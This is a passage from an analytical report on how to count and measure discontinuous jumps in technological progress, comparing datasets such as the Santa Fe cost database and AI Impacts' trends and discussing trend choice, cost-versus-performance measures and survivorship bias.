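| Ten years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Only 20 of the 88 discontinuities in this table are robust. The other 68 were ahead of the researchers' best guess at the trend, but the earlier data were too sparse or irregular for this to be very surprising. In an extreme case, Columbus's second voyage produces a discontinuity of 1,465 years in each of three trends for crossing the Atlantic. None of the three is robust because there was hardly any earlier trend to depart from.

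The 88 discontinuities also come from only 63 events, because one event can affect several related measures. Four overlapping measures of structure height account for 25 of the discontinuities and measures of ship size for about 20 more, so around half of the total comes from two of the 21 areas. Anyone who treats the 88 as independent cases will be far too confident in the result. The related chemicals in the Santa Fe database cause the same problem.

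The 14 large and robust discontinuities come from ten events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, which counts three times, under three measures of height
- the steamship Great Eastern, which counts twice, under two measures of size
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which counts twice, for passengers and for military payloads
- the first working transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858
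- the second, in 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon of the First World War
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, in 1987

None of these belongs to a product that the Santa Fe database covers. If one collection gives a higher count than the other, the difference could come from the subjects, the measures or the search for jumps, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

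The trends without any jump of ten years include the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, the energy of particle accelerators and US deaths from syphilis, which penicillin did not reduce abruptly enough to qualify. AI Impacts also found no such jump in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, measured by bandwidth multiplied by distance, which agrees with what Koh and Magee found for information. But the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic had three jumps of more than a thousand years each, two of them from telegraph cables.

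### How the collections compare

Two other datasets, CHAT and HATCH, record how widely people have adopted technologies, for example the number of telephones or the capacity of power stations in a country. They can't show performance jumps, because a product can spread quickly without getting any better or take decades to spread after a large improvement.

The remaining collections overlap. Computer hardware appears in the Santa Fe database, the MIT data, the six markets and Nordhaus's series, so pooling them would count some of the same progress several times. It is safer to estimate a rate from each collection separately and compare the results.

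The Santa Fe series and those of Sood and colleagues are the most practical for a count based on yearly changes, since both have close to yearly data and neither group was looking for jumps. AI Impacts has the best set of worked examples. The MIT data are most useful for checking long-run rates.

| Collection | Series | What they measure | Period | Spacing | Sources | How the collectors chose them |
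|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Fe database, Our World in Data version | 66 | Mostly unit cost | 1929–2013; 8 to 79 values each | Yearly | Articles, government reports, market research | Available published figures, often from studies of experience curves |
| MIT data (Koh and Magee; Magee and colleagues) | Three functions each for information and energy; later 28 domains with 71 or 73 measures | Functional performance | Several decades; over a century for energy | Irregular; trends use record values | Published technical data | Broad functions first, then domains with long enough measurements |
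| Sood and colleagues | 26, of which 25 used | Main performance feature of the best product on sale | Technologies introduced from 1780 onwards; records to 2009 | Yearly, with 11% of years missing | Journals, press releases, company and museum records | Six markets with long records and varied technologies |
| Nordhaus | One field, computing | Computing power and its cost | About 150 years, to the early 2000s | One point per machine | Historical data on machines, in a background spreadsheet | Computing only |
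| AI Impacts | 38 trends in about 21 areas | Mostly physical features, such as speed, size or height | From three years to several thousand | Irregular; mostly new records | Existing datasets and secondary sources | Suggestions of likely jumps for which data existed |

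## How to calculate the size of a jump

To count jumps in any of these collections, an analyst has to measure each step and choose a threshold. One common measure compares the step with the usual scatter of the series, in standard deviations. AI Impacts instead calculates how many years ahead of its trend the step came. The two measures can give very different results. If the price of solar modules halved in one year, the fall would stand out clearly from the usual scatter, but it would be only about six years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years.

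### Measuring a jump in standard deviations

The surprise, z, is the part of the log change that the drift doesn't explain, divided by the volatility:

z = (log change − μ) / K

For solar modules, a halving in price is a log change of -0.69. Subtracting the drift of -0.10 leaves -0.59, and dividing by the volatility of 0.15 gives -3.9. The minus sign means the price fell faster than expected. The z values below are for improvements, so they omit the sign.

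If yearly changes follow a bell curve and the analyst knows μ and K exactly, an improvement of three standard deviations or more happens by chance about once in 740 years. But the analyst has to estimate both from a short series, which makes false alarms much more common. In the correction Farmer and Lafond derive, the analyst divides z by √(1 + 1/m), where m is the number of earlier changes, and compares the result with a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than a bell curve. With five earlier changes, a z of 3 or more happens by chance about once in 39 years. The 66 series contain 860 changes with at least five before them, so an analyst who always used the latest five would find about 22 "jumps" by chance.

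An analyst should estimate the drift and volatility only from changes before the step. The figures that Farmer and Lafond publish for each technology cover the whole series, so a jump raises the volatility used to judge it. In a series with N changes, no change can be more than (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the average. For ten changes, the limit is 2.85, so an analyst who used whole-series figures and a threshold of three standard deviations would find no jump even if the price fell by 99% in one year.

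Large surprises in neighbouring years may also belong to the same event. Farmer and Lafond excluded eight technologies with unreliable estimates. In 35 of the remaining 45, an unusually large change tends to carry over into the next year. Counting each year as a separate jump would overstate how often jumps happen.

They found little evidence that extreme changes are more common than a bell curve implies. That is mildly reassuring, but a count of yearly jumps depends on one-year errors, and they pooled forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Their simulations suggest that extra extreme changes would mainly affect forecasts a year or two ahead. Their actual one-year errors were larger than the model predicted, though just within the margin of error.

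### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts illustrates its measure with a made-up technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800 units. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The past rate is the average rate of change between the first and last points of the stretch the researchers choose, with no line fitted to the data. This is simple, but one bad value at either end changes the answer. The drift has the same weakness because log changes add up, so their average depends only on the first and last values.

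Superconductors, which lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, provide a real example. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, YBa2Cu3O7 reached 93 kelvin. At the old rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. AI Impacts subtracts the one year that had passed and records a discontinuity of 140 years.

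AI Impacts then included this jump in the trend for the next record, which raised the average rate since 1911 to about 1.17 kelvin a year, nearly three times the previous rate. When another material reached 105 kelvin soon afterwards, AI Impacts recorded a discontinuity of only 10 years. At the old rate, it would have been nearly 30 years.

AI Impacts doesn't calculate jumps for points with fewer than two earlier points, points where it suspects earlier records are missing, or points whose value is too ambiguous.

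### How the two measures relate

The following link between the two measures is this report's own calculation. It assumes an exponential trend with a known drift μ, independent yearly changes with volatility K, and observations n years apart.

1. Call the total log change between two observations L. At the usual rate, that much progress takes L/μ years.
2. The discontinuity in years is D = L/μ − n, so L = μ(D + n).
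3. The expected log change over n years is μn. Subtracting it from L leaves an unexpected change of μD.
4. Independent yearly shocks add up to a standard deviation of K√n over n years.
5. Dividing the size of the unexpected change by that standard deviation gives z = D|μ|/(K√n).

For a discontinuity of ten years, the formula becomes:

**z = 10|μ| / (K√n)**

With yearly data, n is 1, and the required surprise is ten times the ratio of drift to volatility. Wider gaps between data points lower the required surprise. The table gives results for yearly data, using Farmer and Lafond's figures. The last column gives the reverse calculation, the discontinuity for a surprise of three standard deviations.

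| Series | μ | K | z needed for a ten-year jump | Fall in cost needed in one year | Years ahead when z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | -0.50 | 0.24 | 20.8 | 99.6% | 1.4 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | -0.45 | 0.38 | 11.8 | 99.3% | 2.5 |
| Solar modules | -0.10 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 67% | 4.5 |
| Milk | -0.02 | 0.02 | 10 | 20% | 3 |
| Primary aluminium | -0.02 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 20% | 12 |
| Corn | -0.02 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 20% | 25.5 |

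A fast-improving series almost never shows a jump when jumps are measured in years. Memory chips would have to become about 140 times cheaper within a year to register one. A 90% fall in price would be extraordinary for the industry, but only about four years ahead of the trend.

In slow, volatile series, the same measure counts ordinary noise as jumps. Milk, primary aluminium and corn all need a 20% fall to be ten years ahead. A fall that large would be extremely unlikely for milk, but for corn the bell curve implies one about every eight years, and a good harvest after a poor one might be enough. The set of 53 excludes corn because its improvement is not statistically clear, so the choice of set affects how many of these false jumps a count includes.

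Aluminium is in between. A z of 2.5 should come up by chance about once in 160 years, so a series with 39 yearly changes has roughly a one in five chance of containing such a step. But this estimate is very rough, because Farmer and Lafond round their figures to two decimal places. A drift shown as -0.02 could be anything from -0.015 to -0.025. Together with the rounding in K, this puts the required z anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.3, so such a step could come up by chance as often as every 26 years or as rarely as every 2,300. For counting jumps in slow series, it is better to recalculate the drift from the original data.

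Rounding matters much less for fast series, and the published figures can rule out a jump. The solar series has 33 yearly changes, so none can be more than 5.6 standard deviations from the average. A ten-year jump would have to be 6.7 standard deviations from it, so the series can't contain one relative to its whole-period trend. The same argument rules out a ten-year jump in memory chips, where the limit is 5.8 and a ten-year jump would need 11.8. A yearly change could still be ten years ahead of the trend up to that date, if progress had been slower until then.

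It is best to calculate both measures for every step. The surprise shows whether a step stands out from the noise, and the discontinuity in years shows how much sooner it came than the old trend implied. In a series like corn, a step that passes only the threshold in years is weak evidence of a technological jump.

### How the choice of trend changes the answer

Both measures need a trend, and several trends often fit the past data. For the 1987 superconductor, AI Impacts used a straight line, which gives a jump of 140 years. An exponential trend through the same two endpoints gives about 33 years, so whether the jump counts as "large" (more than a hundred years) depends on which trend is used.

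When both trends run through the same first and last points, an exponential always gives a jump of fewer years than a straight line if the measure is rising, and more if it is falling. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* includes a falling measure, the time needed to travel around the world. The first trip by aeroplane, which Sempere dates to 1931, was 11 years ahead of the straight line, fitted to days, and 40.5 years ahead of the exponential, fitted to the logarithm of days. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 1 year ahead of the straight line and 27.5 years ahead of the exponential. Sempere notes that the straight line would eventually have reached negative travel times. A straight line through falling unit costs would likewise reach negative costs, so logarithms are the better choice for the Santa Fe data.

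The choice matters even more for the Great Eastern, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's enormous iron steamship, launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long record for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. This seems reasonable, because three years before the launch, the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the largest of those warships.

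Tonnage is an old measure of cargo capacity. The warships' record tonnage rose from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. The Great Eastern's tonnage was 22,990. At the old rate, the increase from 3,853 to 22,990 would have taken about 419 years. It took three, so the ship was 416 years ahead of the trend. By displacement, the ship's weight, it was 407 years ahead.

The researchers also tried a hyperbola, a curve that rises faster and faster and reaches infinity at a definite date. One over the cube of tonnage had been falling in roughly a straight line, which would have reached zero in about 1869. On that trend, the Great Eastern was only 11 years ahead by tonnage and 13 by displacement.

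The table compares these results for tonnage with two more trends, calculated here from the same data.

| Trend for tonnage | Years ahead |
|---|---|
| Straight line since 1637 | about 1,790 |
| Exponential since 1637 | 416 |
| Exponential since 1804 | about 214 |
| Hyperbola | 11 |

Eleven years was the highest possible score for a ship in 1858, because the hyperbola predicts ships of unlimited size by 1869. A far larger ship would also have been only 11 years ahead.

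The hyperbola fits the warships well and removes all of their discontinuities of ten years or more. But AI Impacts knows of no reason why ship size should follow such a curve, and the curve rises to infinity in 1869, which actual ship sizes did not. The exponential therefore seems a better guide to how unusual the Great Eastern was, although the exact size of the jump depends heavily on the starting year.

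Sempere avoids having to choose an earlier trend by counting how long the Great Eastern remained the longest ship ever built. No ship exceeded its length until 1899, 41 years after its launch. This measure is easy to check, but only in hindsight, and it partly depends on whether anyone wanted to build a longer ship. The Great Eastern was a commercial failure, which probably discouraged others from trying.

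AI Impacts limits these choices with a few rules. It generally assumes that a trend is linear or exponential, leans towards exponential when the shape is unclear, and reconsiders the trend at each new point. It usually treats a trend that isn't curving upwards as linear. A single discontinuity doesn't start a new trend, but after two in a row, AI Impacts generally assumes progress has sped up and measures the third point against the faster rate. This limits the repeated jumps that an outdated trend would produce, as in Nordhaus's computing series.

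The decision to split a series can still create or remove jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no discontinuity of more than ten years when it fits a single straight line to all the records, but finds four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when it divides them into several straight lines. The rate of progress rose from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164 when jet-powered cars arrived in the 1960s.

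### What the "robust" judgement adds

A discontinuity can be huge because there was hardly any earlier progress. The Eiffel Tower was more than 9,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, because that record had barely risen since the pyramids. The tallest structures standing at the time had a clearer recent trend, and the tower was only 54 years ahead of it. AI Impacts judged only the 54-year discontinuity robust.

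Like z, the robust label depends on how large the jump is relative to the scatter in the earlier data, though Grace judges this informally rather than with a formula. Unlike z, the label also allows for doubt about which trend is right, because Grace requires a larger jump when the trend is ambiguous. For example, the speed of military payloads across the Atlantic followed no clear trend before the intercontinental ballistic missile, but the missile raised it from 288 knots to about 10,000, far above any plausible extrapolation.

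"Robust" has no numerical cutoff, so careful researchers could disagree about borderline cases. Grace calls the labels a personal judgement. She wouldn't be surprised if further checking changed one or two entries on the list of ten events behind the large robust discontinuities, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. An error of three in ten would still be large for a base rate calculated from that list.

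## Checking what each series measures: cost, price or performance

The same formulas work on dollars per pound and on miles per hour, but a sudden change in one doesn't imply a sudden change in the other. Most of the Santa Fe series record unit cost, which may barely change when a technology improves a lot and can drop sharply in a year when the technology didn't change at all. Before counting jumps, it is worth checking whether each series measures cost, price or physical performance, and what besides technology could have affected it.

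### Why the collection uses unit cost

Farmer and Lafond used unit cost because they had data on it and could compare it across technologies. A 10% fall in cost means much the same for beer as for transistors, but the taste of beer can't be compared with the speed of a transistor.

Nagy and colleagues concede that what a unit represents may change over time. A transistor in a modern chip may perform quite differently from one that was sold individually, yet both count as one transistor in the series. They add that the emphasis on cost relative to other kinds of performance may also shift. If engineers spent ten years making a product safer instead of cheaper, its cost curve would go flat even though the product had improved.

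Farmer and Lafond give television sets as a bad case for comparing unit prices over time, because their quality rose dramatically. Electricity is a better case, since a kilowatt-hour is always the same amount of energy. But making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, which has affected the price of coal and nuclear power. Part of the price of nuclear electricity therefore paid for cleaner and safer generation, which kilowatt-hours don't measure.

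The data also mix costs with prices. A cost is what the producer spends and a price is what the buyer pays, so the two differ by the producer's margin. Farmer and Lafond say most of their figures are costs and a few are prices, but they use the word "cost" for both. A reader has to check the original publications to find out which is which.

Economists can correct for quality with a hedonic price index, which uses regression to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as a computer's speed or memory, and then removes the part of the price change that comes from changes in those features. Farmer and Lafond wanted to make such corrections, but they would have taken too much work, and dropping every questionable series would have left little data. They argue that better data would probably only improve their forecasts. However, better data could either raise or lower a count of jumps.

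### Advances that barely show in cost data

New capabilities often start out expensive. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* gives an estimate that early sewing machines cut the time needed to make a man's shirt from 14 hours to 75 minutes, about an elevenfold gain. But the public seems to have adopted the machines only later, probably once they were worth the money. If so, the cost of making a shirt fell later than the time did, and perhaps more gradually. AI Impacts looked at the history only very casually, so this is more of an illustration than evidence.

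Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, summarise the economist Shane Greenstein's work on computers from 1968 to 1981. Some jobs needed a large computer, and two small ones with the same total capacity couldn't do them. The first machine that could do such a job let buyers do something they couldn't have done before, however cheap computing had become. Greenstein estimated that these new capabilities provided as much as half of the consumer surplus (the value buyers got beyond what they paid) from computers in the 1970s. A series on the cost per calculation would miss this value.

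Average prices also smooth out sudden changes, because old and new models are on sale together. Suppose a television costs $100 and an equally good new kind costs $50. If the new kind makes up 10%, 30%, 60% and then 90% of sales in successive years, the average price falls from $100 to $95, $85, $70 and $55. The largest yearly log change is -0.24. Black-and-white televisions have a drift of -0.07 and a volatility of 0.08, so this change is a surprise of about two standard deviations, too small to pass a threshold of three. If everyone had switched at once, the surprise would have been almost eight standard deviations.

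Because each series must keep a constant unit, it tends to end where one technology replaces another. This can hide a jump, as the MIT group's narrow domains can. The Santa Fe data track nuclear electricity, solar modules and wind turbines separately, so a sudden switch to a cheaper source would not appear in any of the series. An analyst can avoid this by tracking the price of what the user wants instead of the price of the product that provides it.

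### Two centuries of cheaper light

William Nordhaus, who also compiled the computing series, measured lighting in lumen-hours in the opening paper of *The Economics of New Goods* (1996). A lumen-hour is the light that a source of one lumen gives out in an hour. This unit applies equally to a fire, a gas lamp and an electric bulb, so the series continues when one replaces another.

Bresnahan and Gordon report that a compact fluorescent lamp gives about 30,000 times as much light per unit of energy as an open fire. Light in 1992 cost about one three-hundredth of its 1800 price, without adjusting for inflation. Nordhaus compared this with a hypothetical index based on the price of the energy used for lighting, and found that light became cheaper by 3.6% a year relative to the index. Over 192 years, that compounds to a factor of about a thousand, so the index would have shown the price of light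 roughly tripling instead of falling.

*Seven centuries of energy services* finds an even larger fall for the United Kingdom, where lighting in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it did in 1800. Inflation probably explains much of the difference, since Nordhaus's factor of 300 is not adjusted for it.

Official price indexes miss such gains when a new product comes in. In the US Consumer Price Index of the 1990s, statisticians priced the old and new items in the same month and treated the whole difference in price as a difference in quality. Suppose an evening of gaslight cost ten cents and an equally bright evening of electric light cost five. Statisticians using this method to switch from gas to electric light would record no change in price, even though the price of light had halved.

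New products also entered the index late. Cars were not included until 1935, and video recorders not until 1987, about a decade after they began selling in volume. Yet prices often fall fastest in a product's early years. Bresnahan and Gordon cite an estimate that the real price of American cars, adjusted for quality, fell by about 5% a year from 1906 to 1940, and faster in the first decade.

Pricing the light itself avoids these gaps, but the size of a jump in years still depends on the measure. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists electric filament bulbs at 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and 14.2 in 1990, and compact fluorescent bulbs at 68.3 in 1992. Filament bulbs had improved by about 1.6% a year. At that rate, the nearly fivefold gain would have taken about 99 years. The last two figures are two years apart, so by AI Impacts' method the compact fluorescent bulb was 97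 years ahead of the trend.

BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the price of light in working time instead. In 1900, 60 hours of work paid for ten days of light as bright as 100 candles. By 1990, they paid for ten years of it. A couple of years later, with compact fluorescents, they paid for more than five times as long. That last gain is about the same size as on the previous measure. But the price in working time had already been falling by more than 6% a year, so on this measure the new bulb was only about 23 years ahead of the trend.

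The price trend was steeper because it reflected higher wages and cheaper power as well as better bulbs. Our World in Data says filament bulbs changed very little over the 20th century and that cheaper electricity drove the fall in the price of lighting. So a cost series can show a smaller jump than a performance series even when it fully records the same advance.

Both results are rough. Fluorescent tubes had lit offices for decades, so a record of the most efficient lamp of any kind would show much of the gain earlier. The price in working time fell by almost exactly as much as efficiency rose, which suggests that it includes the electricity but not the bulb. Compact fluorescents were much more expensive than ordinary bulbs, so the full cost of lighting a room must have fallen by less.

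Electric light is another example of a new capability that started out expensive. According to Our World in Data, it became cheaper than gaslight only in the 1920s, about forty years after the bulb of 1883. A series on the cheapest light available would have left out electric light until then, even though it spared people lamps that, in the BBC's words, "dripped, smelt and set fire to things".

Other price series may not miss as much as the ones for lighting. Nordhaus tried to extend the correction to the whole economy. In official data, real wages rose 13-fold between 1800 and 1992, but Nordhaus estimates a 40-fold rise if the bias in prices is low and 190-fold if it is high. The economist Charles Hulten calculated that a 190-fold rise implies an average disposable income of $90 a year in 1800, in 1991 dollars. Bresnahan and Gordon find such figures hard to believe.

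### Improvement before anything is on sale

Cost and production figures start only when somebody makes and sells a product. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) studied technologies that improved quickly before that point. They looked at 13 technologies based on advances in science, according to *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, a later article by one of the two in Issues in Science and Technology. New materials enabled most of the rapid improvements by making better use of some physical effect.

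Wright's law can't describe a technology before production begins, because it relates cost to cumulative production. The original Santa Fe database requires production figures, so it leaves this stage out. For example, the superconductor that AI Impacts found to be 140 years ahead of its trend in 1987 was a laboratory material. It had no unit cost and no output, so no cost series could have recorded the jump. If a company later sells a product made from a new material, the cost series starts from whatever level the research has reached by then. Even a huge advance doesn't show up as a jump, because there is no earlier value to compare it with.

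This doesn't establish that jumps are common before production starts. Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved rapidly, and rapid improvement can be steady. A count based on laboratory results would also include many devices that nobody ever sells.

### Cost falls that aren't advances

Some apparent jumps in cost data come from changes in input prices. Suppose benzene makes up 60% of the cost of styrene, and its price halves in a year. The cost of styrene falls by 30%, a log change of -0.36. With styrene's drift of -0.07 and volatility of 0.05, that is nearly six standard deviations from the expected change, although the styrene plant hasn't changed. The fall is only about four years ahead of the trend, so it wouldn't meet AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. But for primary aluminium, whose drift is -0.02, the same fall would be about 17 years ahead.

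When a temporary rise in costs or prices ends, the fall can also look like a sudden advance if measured from the peak. Nagy and colleagues note that solar costs had recently risen, partly because materials had become more expensive, and that industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived. Nearly all the movement in fossil fuel prices is of this temporary kind. Farmer and Lafond found that the real price of coal had varied by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and they say much the same of oil and gas. The 66 series include both crude oil and petrol.

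Changes in demand also move prices. If producers can expand output only at a rising cost, a surge in demand raises the price and a slump lowers it, even if they make the product the same way. The fall in price when a shortage ends can therefore look like a breakthrough. Farmer and Lafond warn that scarcity might add trends and fluctuations to some of their series.

Bresnahan and Gordon explain that rising production costs can also make a real advance look smaller. When an invention makes any given quantity cheaper to produce, people buy more, and the extra units cost more to make. The price then falls by less than the invention alone would imply.

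A series of prices also reflects the producer's margin. A firm without competitors can keep its price up for years while its costs fall. If a rival then enters the market, the price may drop by a third in one year, and several years of progress will appear in the series as a single jump. Sellers also sometimes cut prices to attract customers. A source that AI Impacts used for the history of aluminium reports that this happened in the early 1900s, though AI Impacts expects the effect to be small.

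Even adjusting for inflation can produce a step. Analysts divide each price by a general price index, called a deflator. If a producer leaves its list price unchanged in a year when general prices rise by 8%, the adjusted price falls by about 7%. For sodium, with a drift of -0.01 and a volatility of 0.02, that fall is about three standard deviations below the drift.

A constant error in the deflator does less harm, because it changes the drift without creating a step. Economists widely believe that the US Consumer Price Index has overstated inflation. If it did so by one percentage point a year, a series deflated by it would appear to improve by an extra 1% a year, half the measured improvement in aluminium. But if statisticians changed how they calculated the index, the error would change too, and so would the drift of every series that used it. A compiler who joined figures in 1958 dollars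 to figures in 1966 dollars without converting them would also create a false step.

An analyst can check a supposed jump by looking at what other series did in the same year, because a fault in the deflator affects every series that uses it, and a change in an input price affects all the products that contain the input. If the cost fell but rose again within a few years, materials or demand were probably responsible. If it stayed low, the cause could still be competition, so the analyst needs to look for a new process or design in the history of the industry.

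### Whether performance jumps more often than cost

All this suggests that physical measures might jump more often than costs, and AI Impacts has some evidence on this. It sorted its 38 trends by what they measure. A "feature" is a desirable characteristic that is far from the whole purpose of the effort, such as a ship's size. A "performance proxy" is closer to the purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day. "Technical" measures are basic physical quantities, and "product" measures concern goods or services that people can use.

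| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity of ten years or more | Trends with one of at least a hundred years | Discontinuities in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 | 73 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the performance of Fat Man, an early atomic bomb, with that of earlier explosives, measured as energy per unit of weight. Fat Man was about 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend. It was still more than 3,000 years ahead if the trend was a straight line or left out the earliest gunpowder data. These figures are slightly too low because they count the whole bomb's weight for Fat Man but only the explosive's weight for the others.

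The costs look quite different. AI Impacts estimated them per ton of TNT equivalent, the amount of explosive that releases as much energy as a ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Approximate cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in recent dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
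| 3,000 nuclear weapons that the US planned in 2013 | $400 |

So the early bombs were no cheaper than TNT for the same energy, and may have been more expensive. The large saving came sometime in the following decades. But the evidence is weak. The $16,800 figure is based on an anecdote in which an airman guessed that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The figures for conventional explosives also leave out the rest of the bomb, so they understate what conventional bombs cost. And AI Impacts found no earlier trend in the cost of explosives, so it couldn't determine whether cost had jumped.

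The first table provides little evidence about whether performance jumps more often than cost, because very few of the 38 trends are costs. Cotton per worker per day, for example, is a physical quantity. The measures closest to cost, such as the real price of books, are among the eight in the last row. Only one of those eight has any discontinuities, and its total of five matches what AI Impacts found for the number of books produced. The price of books dropped steeply after the invention of the printing press, but AI Impacts thought the earlier trend was too ambiguous to tell whether this was a substantial discontinuity.

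The table is better suited to a narrower claim, that single features jump more often than broader measures of how well a product does its job. Discontinuities appear in 13 of the 16 trends for single features and 2 of the 6 for broader measures. If both kinds of trend were equally likely to contain a discontinuity, the chance of a gap at least this wide would be about 1 in 19, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

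But several of the 16 trends overlap. Four measure the height of structures, and three more, judging by the totals, measure speed across the Atlantic. If each group counts as one trend, 8 of 11 product features have a discontinuity, against 2 of 6 performance proxies. A gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in six, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. Ship tonnage and displacement also overlap, so even this overstates the evidence.

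The search was also uneven, because AI Impacts had no formal procedure for choosing cases and relied largely on suggestions of likely jumps. People tend to remember towers for their height and ships for their size, so those are the obvious features to measure. The trends in height also go back more than 4,000 years, so they had far more time to accumulate discontinuities than the trend in chess programs, which starts in 1984.

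A physical feature can also jump because someone spends much more money. A government or shipping company with a large enough budget can build something twice as big as anything before it, even if a dollar buys no more than it did before. The Great Eastern, for example, was a huge jump in size but a commercial failure. Dividing performance by cost would remove many such jumps. This is a reason to expect the pattern that AI Impacts found, but also to doubt that all of those jumps were advances in technology.

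### The case for cost

Even if physical measures jump more often, cost may be the better guide to what matters to users. For example, AI Impacts found that argon flashes increased the maximum intensity of artificial light by as much as about a thousand years of progress at past rates would have. But households don't use argon flashes for lighting, and they care about the cost of ordinary light.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests one possible reason why progress in cost-effectiveness might be smoother: people take up a project as soon as it becomes worth doing. If projects get a little cheaper every year, anything that would be a bargain this year was already a good deal last year, and someone would have done it then. New technologies could still suddenly be very good, but only if they were also very expensive.

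Grace points out that nuclear weapons don't fit this explanation, although they seem to at first. A few years before their first use, even physicists generally thought they were impossible, so nobody had considered the investment and turned it down. Once people took the possibility seriously, they thought it was worth a significant fraction of GDP.

Grace finds some support in the nuclear case for another explanation, that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most and find many small ones. Militaries care about energy per pound, but they care more about what they get for their money. Grace guesses that progress generally becomes smoother as the measure gets closer to what people want.

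That argument favours unit cost only if the cost covers everything the user must pay for. A military wants destruction per dollar, or a better chance of winning the war, and it has to deliver its explosives as well as buy them. Conventional bombs with the same energy as one nuclear weapon need many aeroplanes instead of one, and Grace notes that the planes and crews appear to cost much more than the bombs. If the cost per ton of TNT equivalent included delivery, nuclear weapons might show a large jump in cost-effectiveness as well.

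## Checking which technologies were included and which left out

Even a perfect measure of cost describes only the technologies in the collection. An analyst can count a technology's jumps only if it stayed in production long enough to leave a record, somebody published that record, and the analyst kept it. A common and reasonable worry is that missing failures make average progress look faster than it was. Missing technologies can also make jumps look either more common or rarer, depending on why they are missing.

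### Technologies that failed early

In *How useful are learning curves, really?*, Clancy explains how survivorship bias gets into cost data. A young technology that doesn't become cheaper never matures, and people forget it. The technologies in wide use today therefore tend to be ones that became cheap enough to reach a mass market.

Studying only the technologies that survived exaggerates the drift, even if luck alone decides which ones survive. Suppose many technologies get cheaper by about 3% a year on average, with a volatility of 0.10, and buyers give up on any whose cost hasn't halved within ten years. About one in nine survives. The survivors' costs fell by about 8% a year, so a historian who studied only them would estimate a rate almost three times the true one.

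A steeper drift makes later jumps look smaller when measured in years. If the cost of one surviving technology then fell by 30% in a single year, the drop would put it about 11 years ahead of the true trend but only about three years ahead of the measured one, so the jump would no longer meet a ten-year threshold.

But technologies that jumped can also be more likely to survive. Suppose that ten technologies out of 100 have a breakthrough that halves their cost, and all ten survive. If each of the other 90 has a one-in-nine chance of surviving, about ten of them will survive too. Half of the survivors then have a jump in their history, compared with a tenth of the original group.

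Which effect is stronger depends on when the breakthroughs happen. A breakthrough that makes a product worth selling may well come before the ten unbroken years of figures that the original Santa Fe database requires, in which case the series would show only the later decline. So survivorship could raise or lower the number of jumps in the Santa Fe data, and we can't tell which from the data.

The ten-year rule also excludes successful products with short lives, such as one replaced by a better product after six years. A product that fails commercially can still be a jump in technology. The Great Eastern lost money, so a collection limited to profitable ships would have missed one of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' data.

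One way to reduce survivorship bias is to study products whose buyers cared about something other than price. Clancy describes a study of American production in the Second World War, when military needs drove orders more than cost did, so a bomber didn't have to become cheap to stay in production. The study has figures on hours of labour per unit for 152 vehicles, mostly aircraft, and on the cost of 523 products. But it has only two cost figures for each product, which isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a trend, and its labour figures cover only the war.

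### Curves that nobody published

The Santa Fe data come from published experience curves, not a representative sample, so Lafond and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to other products. They know of no database with suitably comparable unit costs for all products.

People who publish experience curves are usually interested in steady declines, so a product whose cost rose or fell all at once makes a poor example. The Boston Consulting Group promoted the experience curve, so it had a reason to choose good examples for its book, though this doesn't prove that it did. I suspect that selection for publication lowers the number of jumps in the Santa Fe data. There are exceptions, such as DNA sequencing, which may have attracted attention because its cost fell so sharply.

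Direct evidence of publication bias is hard to find. Urban Cruise Ship's *Learning by Doing*, a web page on learning curves and energy policy, claims that high learning rates are more likely to be published than low ones, but it gives no source. (A learning rate is the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production.) The page does suggest how such bias could arise. Researchers allow for subsidies and commodity prices in different ways, so their estimates for similar technologies vary widely, which would make it possible to favor the more impressive ones.

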